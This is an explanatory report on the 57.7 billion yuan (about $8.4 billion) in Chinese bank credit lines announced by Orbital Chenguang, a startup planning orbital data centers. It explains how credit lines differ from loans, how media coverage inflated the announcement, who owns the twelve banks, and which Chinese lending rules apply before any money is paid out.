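# The $8.4 billion in Chinese bank credit lines for Orbital Chenguang's orbital data centers

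## The company, its project and the banking terms needed here

Orbital Chenguang is a Beijing startup that wants to run data centers on satellites. In April 2026 it announced that twelve Chinese banks had offered it strategic credit lines of up to 57.7 billion yuan, about $8.4 billion. A credit line is the most a bank says it is prepared to lend, and the company owes nothing until it borrows. The total combines signed strategic credit agreements with letters of intent, according to *太空算力真火，创企3个月融资已3轮*, a June 2026 report in *Shanghai Securities News* (上海证券报). No published account shows any bank paying out money under the lines.

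### The company, the institute and the consortium

Orbital Chenguang, whose full English name is Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology, was founded in December 2024. The Beijing Astro-future Institute of Space Technology (the institute) incubated it as its first business and still controls it. Zhang Shancong directs the institute and is the company's chairman and chief scientist. 上海证券报 reports that the company is at the engineering validation stage, which means it is still finding out whether its hardware works.

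Before the bank credit lines, the institute had received at least 140 million yuan from the computer maker Lenovo and the Beijing city government, according to China in Space's *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed*. The credit lines total roughly four hundred times that amount.

In November 2025 the institute also became the leader of an industrial consortium. The consortium had 24 member organizations at its launch, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to build space data center 700-800 km above Earth* (2025). A year later it had 54, including satellite makers, launch firms, ground-control operators and users of satellite data, according to 张's *Beijing News* article *北京太空数据中心建设取得重大阶段性进展，稳步推进“算力上天* (2026). Members supply the parts; for example, the laser terminal, electric thruster and main electronics in the project's test satellite each came from a different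 firm, according to *京研“算力上天”技术启动验证* (2026) by 北京日报 (*Beijing Daily*).

The division between the institute and the company is unclear. 北京日报 credits the institute with the overall design of that satellite, which was launched in July 2026, while 付 (2026), in *力箭一号“一箭5星”发射成功*, credits Orbital Chenguang. The difference matters to a bank because it lends to one legal entity and relies on that entity's income and assets for repayment. The other members of the consortium owe nothing on the company's loans unless they sign guarantees.

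### Why put servers in orbit

Data centers on the ground need electricity, land and cooling, which often takes a lot of water, and demand for AI is straining the supply of all of these. Cheng Bin, an aerospace engineer at Tsinghua University, told 北京日报 that data centers now compete with people for land and water. The newspaper reports that Beijing added 22,000 P of AI computing (one P is 10^15 floating-point operations a second) in the first half of 2026, reaching 82,000 P, and that the industry still runs short. In Xinhua's *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services* (2026), Yu Guobin, a Chinese space official, makes similar complaints about ground data centers and adds that their coverage is limited.

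Interest in orbital data centers extends beyond China. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a University of Virginia report, treats them as a possible way to avoid relying on power grids that cannot easily supply the terawatts an AI race may require. In November 2026, the American regulator issued its first license for orbital data centers, allowing SpaceX to deploy up to a million satellites, according to 中金在线's *SpaceX太空数据中心获批 太空算力产业链长期成长逻辑持续强化* (2026).

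The institute has chosen a dawn-dusk orbit 700 to 800 km up, which follows the line between Earth's day and night sides. The Sun stays to one side of the satellite's path, so the solar panels can face the light almost continuously, with no cloud or air in between. In most other low orbits, a satellite spends about a third of each lap in Earth's shadow.

The orbit keeps this alignment because Earth bulges slightly at the equator. The bulge's pull turns the plane of the orbit by about one degree a day, which matches the rate at which Earth moves around the Sun, so the satellite stays over the day-night line all year using little fuel. Chinese reports often say the satellites will have sunlight 24 hours a day. Space Daily says, more cautiously, that they will be in sunlight for most of each orbit. At this height, they still pass through Earth's shadow for some weeks around one of the solstices.

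Cooling takes more explaining. Cheng described space as a natural cold store at −269 °C, and the temperature is about right, but a vacuum contains no air or water to carry heat away. A server in orbit can get rid of its heat only by radiating it as infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount:

P = εσAT⁴

Here P is the power radiated in watts, A is the area of the surface in square meters, and T is its temperature in kelvin. ε is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the material radiates, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 27 °C, or 300 K, one square meter radiates at most about 460 watts, which is less than a top-end AI chip draws. An orbital data center doesn't use the water and chillers of a ground center, but it therefore has to carry very large radiators.

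A more modest use for computing in orbit is processing satellite data, which could be worthwhile even if it is no cheaper than computing on the ground. Satellites collect more data than they can send down. Liu Guang, of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told 北京日报 that much of it goes to waste, and a computer in orbit could analyze the images and transmit only the results. China in Space reported that by April 2026 two other Chinese groups, the company ADA Space and Zhejiang Laboratory, had twelve satellites in orbit that run AI models.

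### The Beijing plan and its three phases

Zhang presented the plan on November 27, 2025, at a meeting the institute held with Beijing's science and technology commission. 上海证券报 reported the phases below.

| Years | Work | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2027 | Solve power supply and heat removal, fly test satellites, build a first constellation | 200 kW and 1,000 POPS in total; processing of data that satellites collect |
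| 2028–2030 | Learn to assemble structures in orbit, cut costs, build a second constellation | Processing of data sent up from Earth |
| 2031–2035 | Mass-produce satellites, launch them in bulk and dock them together | Large data centers of about 1 GW each |

One POPS (peta-operation per second) is 10^15 operations a second, so the 2027 target is 10^18. The unit does not specify the type of operation, which matters because an AI chip can do many more operations per second on short, imprecise numbers than on long, precise ones. For example, 北京青年报's *太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台上线运行 北京面向全国开放卫星在轨算力* (2026) specifies that the test satellite's 25 POPS is for four-bit integers, which have about the lowest precision used in AI computing.

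Tang (2025), in *Beijing Institute to Build China's First Space Computing Center*, gives the same target of 1,000 in petaflops, a unit for floating-point arithmetic, which is normally more precise. Tang also reports a goal of 400,000 petaflops by 2030 and says this would match the capacity of all the ground data centers in China at the time of writing. If the planners were counting four-bit operations, that comparison is wrong, and the orbital system would be much smaller than it suggests.

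Two hundred kilowatts will run one or two racks of the latest AI servers. According to Yang and Wang (2025), in *Beijing institute plans to build space data centers*, a single center of the last phase would need 5,000 times as much power, and the institute wants sixteen of them, totaling about 16 GW. Each would hold around a million processor cards.

The project's commercial prospects depend heavily on its second phase, which Yang and Wang report is meant to bring the cost of computing in orbit to about the level on the ground. Until that happens, a customer in Shanghai who wants to train a model has little reason to send the data to a satellite. Operators of observation satellites might pay for nearby computing before then, but that market is far smaller than the one a gigawatt center would need.

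The schedule has already slipped a little. In November 2025 the institute expected to launch its first satellite by early 2026, but the launch came in late July. Zhang had told reporters that "we need to take this small step first", according to Tang. 张 reports that Zhang has announced a second-generation test satellite for 2027, along with more work on power, cooling and assembly in orbit, and a move toward small-scale demonstration. The 200 kW constellation is due by the end of that year. It would need more than thirty times the peak power of the one satellite now flying, so the target looks hard to meet.

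City officials have said that Beijing will increase its support, and they consider the project a priority for making the capital an international center of innovation. Neither Xinhua nor Tang gives an amount for the promised support. Such political support does not oblige the city to repay a company's debts.

### Credit lines, loans and shares

A letter of intent from a bank states that it is willing to consider lending to a client, and normally binds neither side. If talks go further, the two may sign a framework agreement that sets a ceiling on lending, say 500,000 yuan for a new bakery. This ceiling is the client's credit line, and each loan under it still needs later approval and its own contract. When the client is a company, Chinese banks call the framework a strategic credit agreement.

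Some months later she finds an oven for 80,000 yuan. She applies, the bank checks the purchase and her accounts, they sign a loan contract, and the bank pays. This payment is called the drawdown. She then owes 80,000 yuan plus interest, and 420,000 yuan of the line remains unused.

Whether the bank could have turned her down depends on whether the line was committed. Under a committed line, the bank must lend if the borrower meets the conditions in the contract, and banks usually charge a fee for this commitment. Under an uncommitted line, the bank can refuse, for example because it decides that the bakery is a poor risk or that it has lent enough to bakeries this year.

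Some coverage of Orbital Chenguang missed this distinction. Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) called the lines "financing commitments", which a banker would take to mean committed credit. The Chinese description, which refers to agreements in some cases and letters of intent in others, does not support that reading. The company has not published the terms of any of the lines, or how much of the 57.7 billion yuan is covered only by letters of intent.

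Announcements tend to be more specific when a bank has actually lent money. In June 2025 Industrial Bank, one of the twelve, reported the first disbursement of a loan to Bridge Data Centers, which operates ground data centers in Asia. The announcement gave the bank's own share, $142 million, and the purpose, which was to refinance existing projects (CIB, 2025). Announcements of credit lines can also be more specific than Orbital Chenguang's. Two other Chinese satellite firms signed strategic credit agreements in September 2026, each with a ceiling of 5 billion yuan, and *两大银行百亿元“陪跑”，助力企业将超千颗计算卫星送上天* (胡, 2026) reports a first tranche of 500 million yuan for each firm.

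All of this is debt, so a lender can get back only what it lent plus interest, however well the borrower does. If a bank lends 100 yuan for a year at 4 percent and the borrower repays nothing, the bank needs the interest from 25 sound loans of the same size and on the same terms to make up the loss. Banks therefore look for borrowers with steady income or collateral the bank can sell.

In an equity round, a company sells new shares, and the buyers, unlike lenders, have no right to repayment. They lose their money if the company fails, but their shares gain value if it grows. An investor who puts equal sums into ten startups can therefore lose nine of the stakes and still double the total if the tenth rises twentyfold. This is why startups with unproven technology usually raise money by selling shares. Orbital Chenguang has done so too, announcing three rounds in the three months to June 2026,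 but the bank credit on offer to it is unusually large for a company that is still testing its first satellite.

Three of the twelve banks are large state banks, such as Bank of China. The central government is the main shareholder in these banks. Seven are national joint-stock banks, such as China Merchants Bank and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank. They are allowed to operate nationwide and have more varied owners, though state-owned groups are prominent among them. The other two, Bank of Beijing and Bank of Hangzhou, are city banks. City banks mostly grew out of local credit cooperatives, do much of their lending in their home regions, and often have local governments as shareholders.

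## What was announced in April 2026 and by which banks

Orbital Chenguang announced the credit lines itself, on April 20, 2026, together with a sale of shares. The fullest English account is by China in Space, which names all twelve banks:

- Bank of China
- Agricultural Bank of China
- Bank of Communications
- Shanghai Pudong Development Bank
- CITIC Bank
- China Merchants Bank
- China Minsheng Bank
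- Industrial Bank
- Huaxia Bank
- China Everbright Bank
- Bank of Beijing
- Bank of Hangzhou

The company also quoted Chen Liguang of Haisong Capital, one of the firms that bought shares. Chen called orbital computing a key national strategy and core infrastructure for satellite internet and Earth observation. China in Space does not quote anyone from a bank or give a date on which any bank signed anything.

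The 57.7 billion yuan figure therefore comes from the borrower. None of the twelve banks appears to have published a notice confirming its part. This is not suspicious in itself, because although all twelve are listed, a listed bank does not normally have to announce ordinary credit to a customer. An equal share of the total would be 4.8 billion yuan, which is small even for Bank of Hangzhou, the smallest of the twelve, with assets of more than 2 trillion yuan.

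Industrial Bank's silence is a little more telling, because the bank likes to publicize its lending to space companies. Qingdao News's *逐梦苍穹，兴业银行以金融新动能激活高质量发展“空天引擎”* (2026), an October article about that lending, describes loans to a weather satellite company in Jiangsu, a maker of satellite steering parts in Hunan and a satellite operator in Shandong, but does not mention Orbital Chenguang. Most of its examples are loans that the bank's branches had already made, but it also includes a credit ceiling of 10 billion yuan for a developer of large passenger aircraft, so the bank was willing to publicize ceilings too. The article may omit Orbital Chenguang because Industrial Bank had given the company only a letter of intent and did not yet count it as business, but there could be many other reasons, including the company's own wishes.

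### How the wording changed from one report to the next

Two Chinese reports from June 2026 describe the bank documents most precisely. 上海证券报 reported that Orbital Chenguang had signed strategic credit agreements (战略授信协议) with a number of banks or obtained letters of intent (授信意向函). *轨道辰光近日完成新一轮融资* (2026), from the venture capital news service ChinaVenture, has almost the same sentence but gives the number of banks as "more than ten".

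The two sentences are so alike that both probably come from text supplied by the company. They also make the most modest claim of any of the reports, which is another reason to trust them, because a startup trying to attract investors gains nothing by mentioning letters of intent if every bank has signed an agreement. However, China in Space's April account mentions only "strategic credit lines".

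The Chinese sentence uses "or", so it doesn't specify how many banks signed agreements and how many only wrote letters. Eleven of the twelve banks could have signed agreements, or only one.

The English-language coverage mostly followed Jones's report for the trade publication SpaceNews, *China backs orbital data center startup with $8.4 billion in credit lines* (2026). Jones wrote of "extensive credit backing". "Credit lines" is a fair short description of the signed agreements, but it slightly overstates the letters, because a bank can write one before deciding how much it would lend.

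TechRepublic's *China Startup Secures $8.4B in Credit Lines for Orbital Data Center Push* (2026) drew on the SpaceNews report and cautioned that the lines "do not represent immediately deployable capital", but still called them a strong vote of confidence. That may be true of a bank that has studied the project and signed an agreement, but a bank needs much less confidence to sign a letter of intent.

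Semafor, which also cited SpaceNews, used a stronger term, "financing commitments". Chinese banks do issue loan commitment letters (贷款承诺函), and these set specific terms. In November 2026 a Shenzhen branch of Bank of China gave the technology company 云天励飞 (Intellifusion) a letter for a three-year loan of up to 45 million yuan, to be used only for buying back its own shares, according to 金融界's *云天励飞：获中国银行4500万元回购专项贷款承诺函* (2026). Even so, the company told investors that the loan's details would depend on the contract it signed with the bank.

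钛媒体's *和顺电气：取得金融机构不超5400万元回购专项贷款承诺函* (2026) reported in December that China Merchants Bank's Suzhou branch wrote a similar letter for an electrical equipment maker. The letter was for a loan of up to 54 million yuan over at most 36 months, again for a share buyback.

Both banks are among the twelve, and their letters show that they make written commitments when they choose to. Each letter covers less than a thousandth of Orbital Chenguang's total but specifies a branch, a maximum amount, a term and a purpose. Orbital Chenguang has published none of these details for any of its banks, and the June reports in Chinese do not use the word for commitment (承诺).

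*China’s $8.4B Orbital Data Center Push Sets Up Space-Based AI Showdown*, an article on carboncredits.com, first mentions credit lines, but its second sentence calls them "funding" and says they signal one of the largest known investments in orbital computing. The words "funding" and "investments" suggest that the banks have already paid.

Chinese coverage also loosened the wording. The financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) republished the 上海证券报 article with its own summary, which says the company has obtained more than 57.7 billion yuan of bank credit. The summary omits the letters of intent mentioned in the article and presents an exact total as a minimum.

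These reports all trace back to a single announcement, so they do not independently confirm the $8.4 billion figure. Semafor and TechRepublic both relied on SpaceNews, and the carboncredits.com article cites only "media reports".

### Which terms are public

Orbital Chenguang has disclosed the 57.7 billion yuan total and the names of the twelve lenders, but not each bank's share. Equal shares are unlikely, since Agricultural Bank of China has roughly twenty times the assets of Bank of Hangzhou.

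The table compares Orbital Chenguang's credit lines with two other cases. In the first, two other satellite firms signed a pair of strategic credit agreements in September 2026 for a planned constellation of computing satellites called 太空之弦 ("Strings of Space"). The lenders are Agricultural Bank of China and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, according to 胡. In the second, a listed energy company, 顺发恒能 (Shunfa Hengneng), plans to request a credit line from the state-owned China Development Bank, according to 金融界's *顺发恒能拟申请不超14.5亿元综合授信，控股股东万向集团拟无偿担保* (2026).

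| Term | Orbital Chenguang | Strings of Space | Shunfa Hengneng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 57.7 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan | Up to 1.45 billion yuan |
| Amount per bank | Not public (average 4.8 billion) | 5 billion | All from one bank |
| Type of document | Agreements and letters of intent; split not public | Two strategic credit agreements | Planned application |
| First tranche | None announced | 500 million from each bank | None announced |
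| Permitted use | No specific purchase or project named | First tranche is for the constellation and its supporting facilities | Building and running a gas-fired power plant |
| Duration | Not public | Not public | 12 years |
| Interest | Not public | Not public | 2.8 percent |
| Collateral | Not public | Not public | None mentioned |
| Guarantor | Not public | Not public | Parent company, for up to the full amount |
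| Conditions | Not public | Not public | Bank must approve the final terms; shareholders must approve the guarantee |
| Expiry of the offer | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Shunfa Hengneng published more about a credit line it had not yet received than Orbital Chenguang did about the twelve it said it had. This is largely because Shunfa Hengneng is a listed company and has to tell its shareholders about dealings such as the guarantee its parent is offering it. Orbital Chenguang is unlisted and can choose how much to publish. Some startups still give a figure for each bank, as the companies behind Strings of Space did.

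Orbital Chenguang has a listed shareholder, the packaging maker 顺灏股份 (Shunho), but Shunho has not provided the missing information. When an investor asked in September 2026 about the startup's next satellite, Shunho referred the question to Orbital Chenguang's website and social media account, according to Shunho's record of the meeting.

For comparison, Shunho announced in August 2026 that it planned to request ordinary credit lines of its own from three banks, totaling 310 million yuan (*关于公司向银行申请综合授信额度的公告*). The request to Huaxia Bank, which is also one of Orbital Chenguang's twelve banks, was for 80 million yuan. Orbital Chenguang's average credit line per bank is sixty times that amount.

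Shunho planned to use its lines for short-term loans and bank acceptances, in which the bank promises to pay a company's supplier on a later date. It would not have to provide a guarantee, and it could reuse the credit as it repaid. The contracts would set the length of each line and the final amounts. Orbital Chenguang has not said which of these products its lines cover. If some of the 57.7 billion yuan is for acceptances or guarantees, it could borrow less than that in cash.

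The split between signed agreements and letters of intent matters more than any of this. If each bank offered the average amount, agreements with six banks would cover about 29 billion yuan. Agreements with only two would cover less than 10 billion, and the rest of the announced total would be letters of intent.

The guarantor is nearly as important. If Shunfa Hengneng's power plant failed to earn enough to repay the loan, the lender would have a claim on Wanxiang Group, a much larger company. For Orbital Chenguang, the obvious guarantors would be the institute that controls it or a company owned by the city of Beijing. Neither the institute nor the city has announced a guarantee. Without one, the banks would have to rely on the startup's future income or on its satellites as collateral, which nobody can repossess.

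Another Industrial Bank loan suggests what terms Orbital Chenguang might eventually get. The bank lent to 应龙卫星 (Yinglong), a weather satellite company in Jiangsu, for a project whose first satellite reached orbit in August 2026. According to 紫牛新闻's *“应龙风光一号”卫星的背后* (2026), the loan runs for seven years, long enough to build and launch the satellite and then operate it until income is steady. The company can draw the money only when it meets conditions tied to the launch's progress.

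Industrial Bank also received a warrant, a right to buy shares in the company later. If Yinglong does well, the bank can share in the growth, which makes up for some of the risk of lending without collateral. 紫牛新闻 writes that the company gets cheap money without diluting its owners' shares, but their shares would be diluted if the warrant were used to buy new stock. Neither the loan amount nor the interest rate is public.

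If Industrial Bank applied the same approach to Orbital Chenguang, the startup could draw money only as its satellites moved toward launch. The credit could then help pay for hardware the company was ready to build, but would be of little use for early research.

The amounts would probably also start small. The same bank's branch in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, had provided just over 1.5 billion yuan to more than 40 aerospace and satellite navigation companies by the end of July 2026, an average of under 40 million yuan each, according to *兴业银行长沙分行：为湖南逐梦空天护航* (董, 2026). One twelfth of Orbital Chenguang's total is more than three times what the branch provided to all of these companies combined.

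Some other companies also have large credit ceilings from a single bank. Industrial Bank makes 10 billion yuan available to the aircraft developer, about twice the average share, but that company runs China's national program to build large passenger aircraft, and the bank describes their relationship as long-term. Agricultural Bank of China's 5 billion yuan for one of the Strings of Space startups is a closer match, and it suggests that Chinese banks are willing to put figures of this size in a strategic credit agreement with a young space company.

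### Who owns the twelve banks

Semafor called the lenders "state-owned or -linked banks". The table below lists each bank's largest shareholder. The stakes are approximate, date from around mid-2025, and include shares held through subsidiaries.

| Bank | Largest shareholder | Stake | Who is behind that shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of China | Central Huijin | 59% | Central government |
| Agricultural Bank of China | Central Huijin | 40% | Central government |
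| Bank of Communications | Ministry of Finance | 35% | Central government |
| CITIC Bank | CITIC Group | About two thirds | Central government |
| China Everbright Bank | China Everbright Group | Just under half | Central government |
| China Merchants Bank | China Merchants Group | 30% | Central government |
| Shanghai Pudong Development Bank | Shanghai International Group | About a quarter | City of Shanghai |
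| Industrial Bank | Fujian's financial investment company | Under a fifth | Fujian province |
| Huaxia Bank | Shougang Group | 22% | City of Beijing |
| China Minsheng Bank | Dajia Life Insurance | 17% | An insurance rescue fund |
| Bank of Beijing | ING | 13% | Private investors in a Dutch bank |
| Bank of Hangzhou | Investment companies of the city | A minority | City of Hangzhou |

Central Huijin is a holding company through which the central government owns shares in banks. The Ministry of Finance has another 35 percent of Agricultural Bank of China, so the central government owns about three quarters of the bank.

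Central government bodies thus hold clear majorities in three of the twelve banks: Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China and CITIC Bank. They also have by far the largest stakes in Bank of Communications and Everbright, so "state-owned" describes all five reasonably well.

The other seven are harder to label. China Merchants Bank, Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, Industrial Bank, Huaxia, Minsheng and Bank of Beijing all say that no shareholder controls them. At Huaxia, for example, an arm of the national electricity grid company has nearly as many shares as Shougang, a steel group owned by the city of Beijing, and a state-owned insurer also has a large stake. These shareholders are all part of the state, but they are separate organizations with different interests.

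Bank of Beijing's largest single shareholder is the Dutch bank ING. The next two are companies owned by the city, which together hold about 17 percent, more than ING. Calling the bank "state-linked" is fair, as long as the phrase does not imply that the city can make decisions alone.

Minsheng's ownership is the hardest to classify. Mostly private companies founded the bank in 1996, and private businesses such as the farming group New Hope are still among its main shareholders. The state acquired its link to Minsheng largely by accident, after regulators seized the insurer Anbang in 2018. Anbang had built up a big stake in the bank, which Dajia acquired when it took over Anbang's insurance business.

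Nearly all of Dajia belongs to a fund that protects policyholders when an insurer fails. Insurers finance the fund through a levy, and a state-owned company manages it. Dajia's 17 percent stake, the largest in Minsheng, is therefore in public hands, but as the result of a rescue, and it does not give Dajia control of the bank. Of the twelve banks, Minsheng fits the description "state-linked" least well.

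### What state ownership shows about the lending

The Communist Party chooses the top managers of China's large state banks, and their careers depend partly on how well they serve national goals. One of those goals, under the current five-year plan, is for China to become a strong space power. Executives at these banks therefore have good reason to receive a company like Orbital Chenguang politely and to sign an agreement that costs the bank little.

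However, state ownership alone is weak evidence that the government arranged the credit. The state is a leading shareholder in most of China's large banks, so almost any dozen that a Beijing startup approached would have been state-linked, whether or not officials were interested in the company.

The twelve banks also have different state owners, including the central government, the cities of Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, and Fujian province. As a shareholder, Shanghai has no obvious reason to help a project meant to strengthen Beijing as a technology center. No single shareholder could have instructed all twelve banks, so if they did receive a common instruction, it probably came through the Party or the financial regulators.

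Beijing's influence as an owner is most plausible at Huaxia and Bank of Beijing, because the city supports the orbital data center project and owns companies with large stakes in both banks. Even there, it would need other shareholders' cooperation to force a decision through. A guarantee from the city or a written official request for banks to support the company by name would be firmer evidence that the banks were directed to lend, but neither has come to light.

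Industrial Bank's work in Hunan shows how official guidance and a bank's own judgment can combine. According to 董, writing on behalf of the bank, the provincial financial regulator had identified 160 companies in aerospace and satellite navigation, and the bank's Changsha branch treated them as a priority. Officials therefore influenced which companies the bank approached. The branch then assessed each company's research, patents and products, and by July 2026 it had served a little over 40 of the 160. Some of the others may have borrowed elsewhere or not wanted a loan, but being on the list did not guarantee one.

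Banks also have ordinary commercial reasons to sign up early. Space companies spend heavily for years before they earn much, and 范 (2026) notes in Caixin's *商业航天概念持续爆火 银行如何掘金？* that traditional finance suits them badly. A bank that builds a relationship early can sell the company other services later, or take a stake in it.

Industrial Bank did this with 揽月机电 (Lanyue), which makes satellite steering parts in Hunan. The bank lent the company 10 million yuan without collateral when orders grew quickly in 2024, and raised Lanyue's credit ceiling in September 2025. Two months later, an affiliate of the bank bought shares in the company. Lanyue already had products and customers when it received the first loan. Its parts have now flown on more than 300 satellites.

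Orbital Chenguang has much less to show a lender, but a letter of intent would let a bank start a similar relationship at almost no cost. That could explain why twelve competing banks were willing to associate themselves with the same startup. Each could hope to become its main bank if the project succeeded and still decline to lend if it did not.

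## What Chinese banking rules require before a credit line becomes a loan

Even a willing bank must complete certain steps before it can lend Orbital Chenguang any money. Most of these steps come from two sets of rules that China's bank regulator, the National Financial Regulatory Administration, brought into force on July 1, 2024. The first, *固定资产贷款管理办法* (2024), covers loans for fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. The second, *流动资金贷款管理办法* (2024), covers working-capital loans, which pay for day-to-day costs such as wages and supplies.

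### Which rules cover a loan for satellites

A company that builds satellites would mainly need fixed-asset loans. Neither set of rules mentions satellites, but aircraft are a close comparison because both are expensive equipment that a company orders well ahead and then operates for years. According to *信贷业务监管新规对航空金融贷款融资的影响* (朱, 孟 and 晏, 2024), the rules affect almost every kind of aircraft loan, including loans for advance payments before delivery.

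Orbital Chenguang could not avoid the fixed-asset rules by asking for working capital instead. Borrowers may not spend working-capital loans on fixed assets, and the loans normally last three years at most. A bank also may not lend more than the borrower needs for its operations. The regulator suggests this formula for the need:

Working capital = last year's sales × (1 − last year's profit margin) × (1 + expected sales growth) ÷ number of times working capital turns over in a year

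The bank then subtracts the company's own funds and any working capital it already gets elsewhere. For example, a company might have sales of 100 million yuan, a profit margin of 10 percent, expected growth of 20 percent and working capital that turns over twice a year. It would need 54 million yuan of working capital. If it had 20 million of its own and none from elsewhere, the bank could lend 34 million.

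With the same ratios and no funds of its own, a company would need sales of almost 9 billion yuan to justify a working-capital loan of 4.8 billion, the average credit line per bank in this deal. For a company with no sales last year, the formula gives zero. Banks may use other methods, especially for small firms, but the regulator can punish them for lending more than the borrower needs.

A loan for a large constellation would probably count as project finance, a type of fixed-asset loan in which the borrower is usually a company set up for one project and repays mainly from the project's income. The 2024 rules repealed China's separate 2009 guidance on project finance and took over most of its content, according to *“三个办法”解读（下）* (郑, 鄢 and colleagues, 2024).

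### From the first agreement to approval

Suppose one of the twelve banks has signed a strategic credit agreement with a ceiling of 4.8 billion yuan. Orbital Chenguang then applies to the bank for a loan of 400 million yuan to help build a batch of satellites that will cost 500 million. The figures are invented, but the steps are the ones the rules require.

The application is the first document about a particular loan. The credit limit in the earlier agreement may not be entirely for loans, because "credit" (授信) in the regulator's *商业银行授信工作尽职指引* (2004) also includes guarantees, letters of credit and bank acceptances.

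Before it takes the application further, the bank must check that the company has a good credit record and a clear, lawful way to repay. The project must comply with national policies on industry, land and the environment, and its owners must put in enough of their own money. If the borrower is a new company created for the project, its controlling shareholder, which might be Orbital Chenguang or the institute, also needs a good credit record.

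The bank's staff then carry out due diligence, investigating the borrower and the project and writing a report. They look at the company's ownership and finances, the permits, the contractors' qualifications, the source of the owners' money and the expected cash flow. Few loan officers can judge whether a radiator will work in orbit for five years. For project finance, the bank must have staff who can assess the risks, and it can also hire outside technical, legal and insurance advisers.

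The bank then assesses the loan's risk, mainly whether the borrower will be able to repay. It has to consider whether the technology works, who will buy the product and how changes in policy or prices could affect the project. For Orbital Chenguang, the sales forecast may be harder to defend than the engineering, because computing in orbit has no established market.

The people who approve the loan must be independent of those who bring in the business. Chinese banks often give the decision to a loan review committee (贷审委), one of the bodies covered in *信贷业务管理制度与组织体系*, a textbook chapter from Tsinghua University Press. Bigger decisions go to higher levels of the bank. For example, a fixed-asset loan of more than ten years needs approval from head office or a level it has authorized. The manager who signs a strategic agreement may therefore have no authority to approve the loans under it.

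The bank also has to decide what security to require. In project finance it should, in principle, take a claim on the project's assets or expected income. It can also require insurance and a pledge of shares in the project company. Since a lender couldn't repossess a satellite, it would probably care more about customer contracts, launch insurance and guarantees.

A bank may make unsecured fixed-asset loans, a permission 郑 and colleagues list among the main changes in 2024. The bank must explain in its risk report why it considers such a loan safe enough.

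### When the bank becomes bound

The bank normally becomes bound when it signs the loan contract, which must state the amount, term, interest rate, purpose, repayment plan and conditions for drawdown. Under China's Civil Code, a lender that fails to provide an agreed loan on time must compensate the borrower for the resulting loss. However, the bank has to release the money only if the borrower meets the drawdown conditions.

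Letters of intent usually have much less legal force. Under a 2023 interpretation by China's Supreme People's Court, a letter that only expresses an intention to do business, with no agreement to sign a contract within a set period, is not a preliminary contract. A company with such a letter could not sue the bank for refusing to lend, although it might have a claim if the bank had negotiated in bad faith.

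Whether a strategic credit agreement binds the bank depends on its wording. A bank that promised to sign a loan contract by a certain date and on identifiable terms could owe damages for backing out. But these agreements usually leave every loan to the bank's later approval, in which case the bank would be free to refuse.

The loan contract would also restrict the company. Under the fixed-asset rules, the borrower has to promise to get the bank's consent before merging, transferring shares, guaranteeing another company's debts or substantially increasing its own borrowing. Orbital Chenguang has twelve potential lenders, so once one bank had lent, the company might need that bank's permission to take a large loan from another.

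### Paying out the money and watching the project

Once the contract is signed, the company can ask for its first drawdown. The owners must already have paid in the same fraction of their share as the company is drawing from the loan. In the example, the owners are funding 100 million yuan of the 500 million and the loan covers the other 400 million, so a first drawdown of 160 million requires 40 million from the owners. The actual progress of the work must also match the amount already spent.

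A separate department or officer at the bank checks these conditions before the bank releases the money. For any single payment above 10 million yuan, the bank must check the documents and send the money to the supplier through the borrower's account, in principle within five working days. If the company owes a satellite manufacturer 60 million yuan, for example, it cannot take the cash and pay the bill later. Before paying, the bank can also ask the borrower, the contractor and an independent firm to inspect the work together.

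Most payments for satellites and rockets would exceed 10 million yuan, so a credit line under these rules would work more like an arrangement for paying approved bills than like a bank balance.

The bank must keep monitoring the project after it pays out money. It may stop further payments if the company's finances worsen or the work falls behind the spending. If the batch of satellites costs 600 million yuan instead of 500 million, and the bank agrees to lend more, the owners must cover at least 20 million of the extra 100 million.

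When a loan depends on the project's income, the first payment of principal is due within a year of the project being ready for use. After that, the borrower normally pays at least twice a year, though the bank can allow yearly payments. If the satellites worked for five years and the company repaid the 400 million yuan evenly over that time, it would owe 40 million yuan every six months, plus interest.

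The bank can extend a loan, but for loans of more than a year, the extensions cannot total more than half the original term. A seven-year loan could therefore run for at most ten and a half years, which may be longer than the satellites last.

### What borrowing the full amount would cost the owners

Chinese banks price their loans from a benchmark, the loan prime rate. A cut in May 2025 lowered it to 3.0 percent for one-year loans and 3.5 percent for loans of more than five years. Each bank agrees on the actual rate with its borrower, and special central bank funding can make some technology loans cheaper.

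If Orbital Chenguang borrowed all 57.7 billion yuan at 3 percent, it would owe about 1.73 billion yuan a year in interest. At 3.5 percent, which fits long-term equipment loans better, it would owe about 2.02 billion. The institute's 140 million yuan from Lenovo and the city of Beijing would cover about one month of interest at the lower rate. These interest figures exclude repayment of principal.

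China's State Council also requires owners to fund a minimum share of each investment project's cost with their own money, called project capital. The minimum varies by industry and is 40 percent for steel. The council's 2015 list sets no specific minimum for satellites or orbital data centers, so the general minimum of 20 percent would apply.

If all the credit were for fixed assets and the owners funded 20 percent of the project, the 57.7 billion yuan of loans would cover the other 80 percent. The whole project would then cost about 72.1 billion yuan, of which the owners would pay about 14.4 billion.

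The 20 percent is a minimum. A bank has to consider the project's risk when it decides how much to lend, and could reasonably ask the owners of a company with unproven technology to fund a larger share. If they had to fund 40 percent, borrowing the full 57.7 billion yuan would require about 38.5 billion of their own money.

A 2019 State Council notice lets some infrastructure projects with reliable returns, such as roads and railways, reduce the ratio by up to five percentage points. With a five-point cut, the owners would need about 10.2 billion yuan, but orbital data centers do not clearly qualify. The State Council can also approve lower ratios for major national projects, but no such approval for Orbital Chenguang has been announced.

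The owners could not fund their share with ordinary debt, because it does not count as project capital. The 2019 notice lets them raise up to half of that capital through certain financial instruments that count as equity. With a 20 percent capital requirement, they would still need about 7.2 billion yuan from other sources. A bank that paid out its loan before the matching capital arrived would risk a regulatory penalty.

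### When several banks lend to one company

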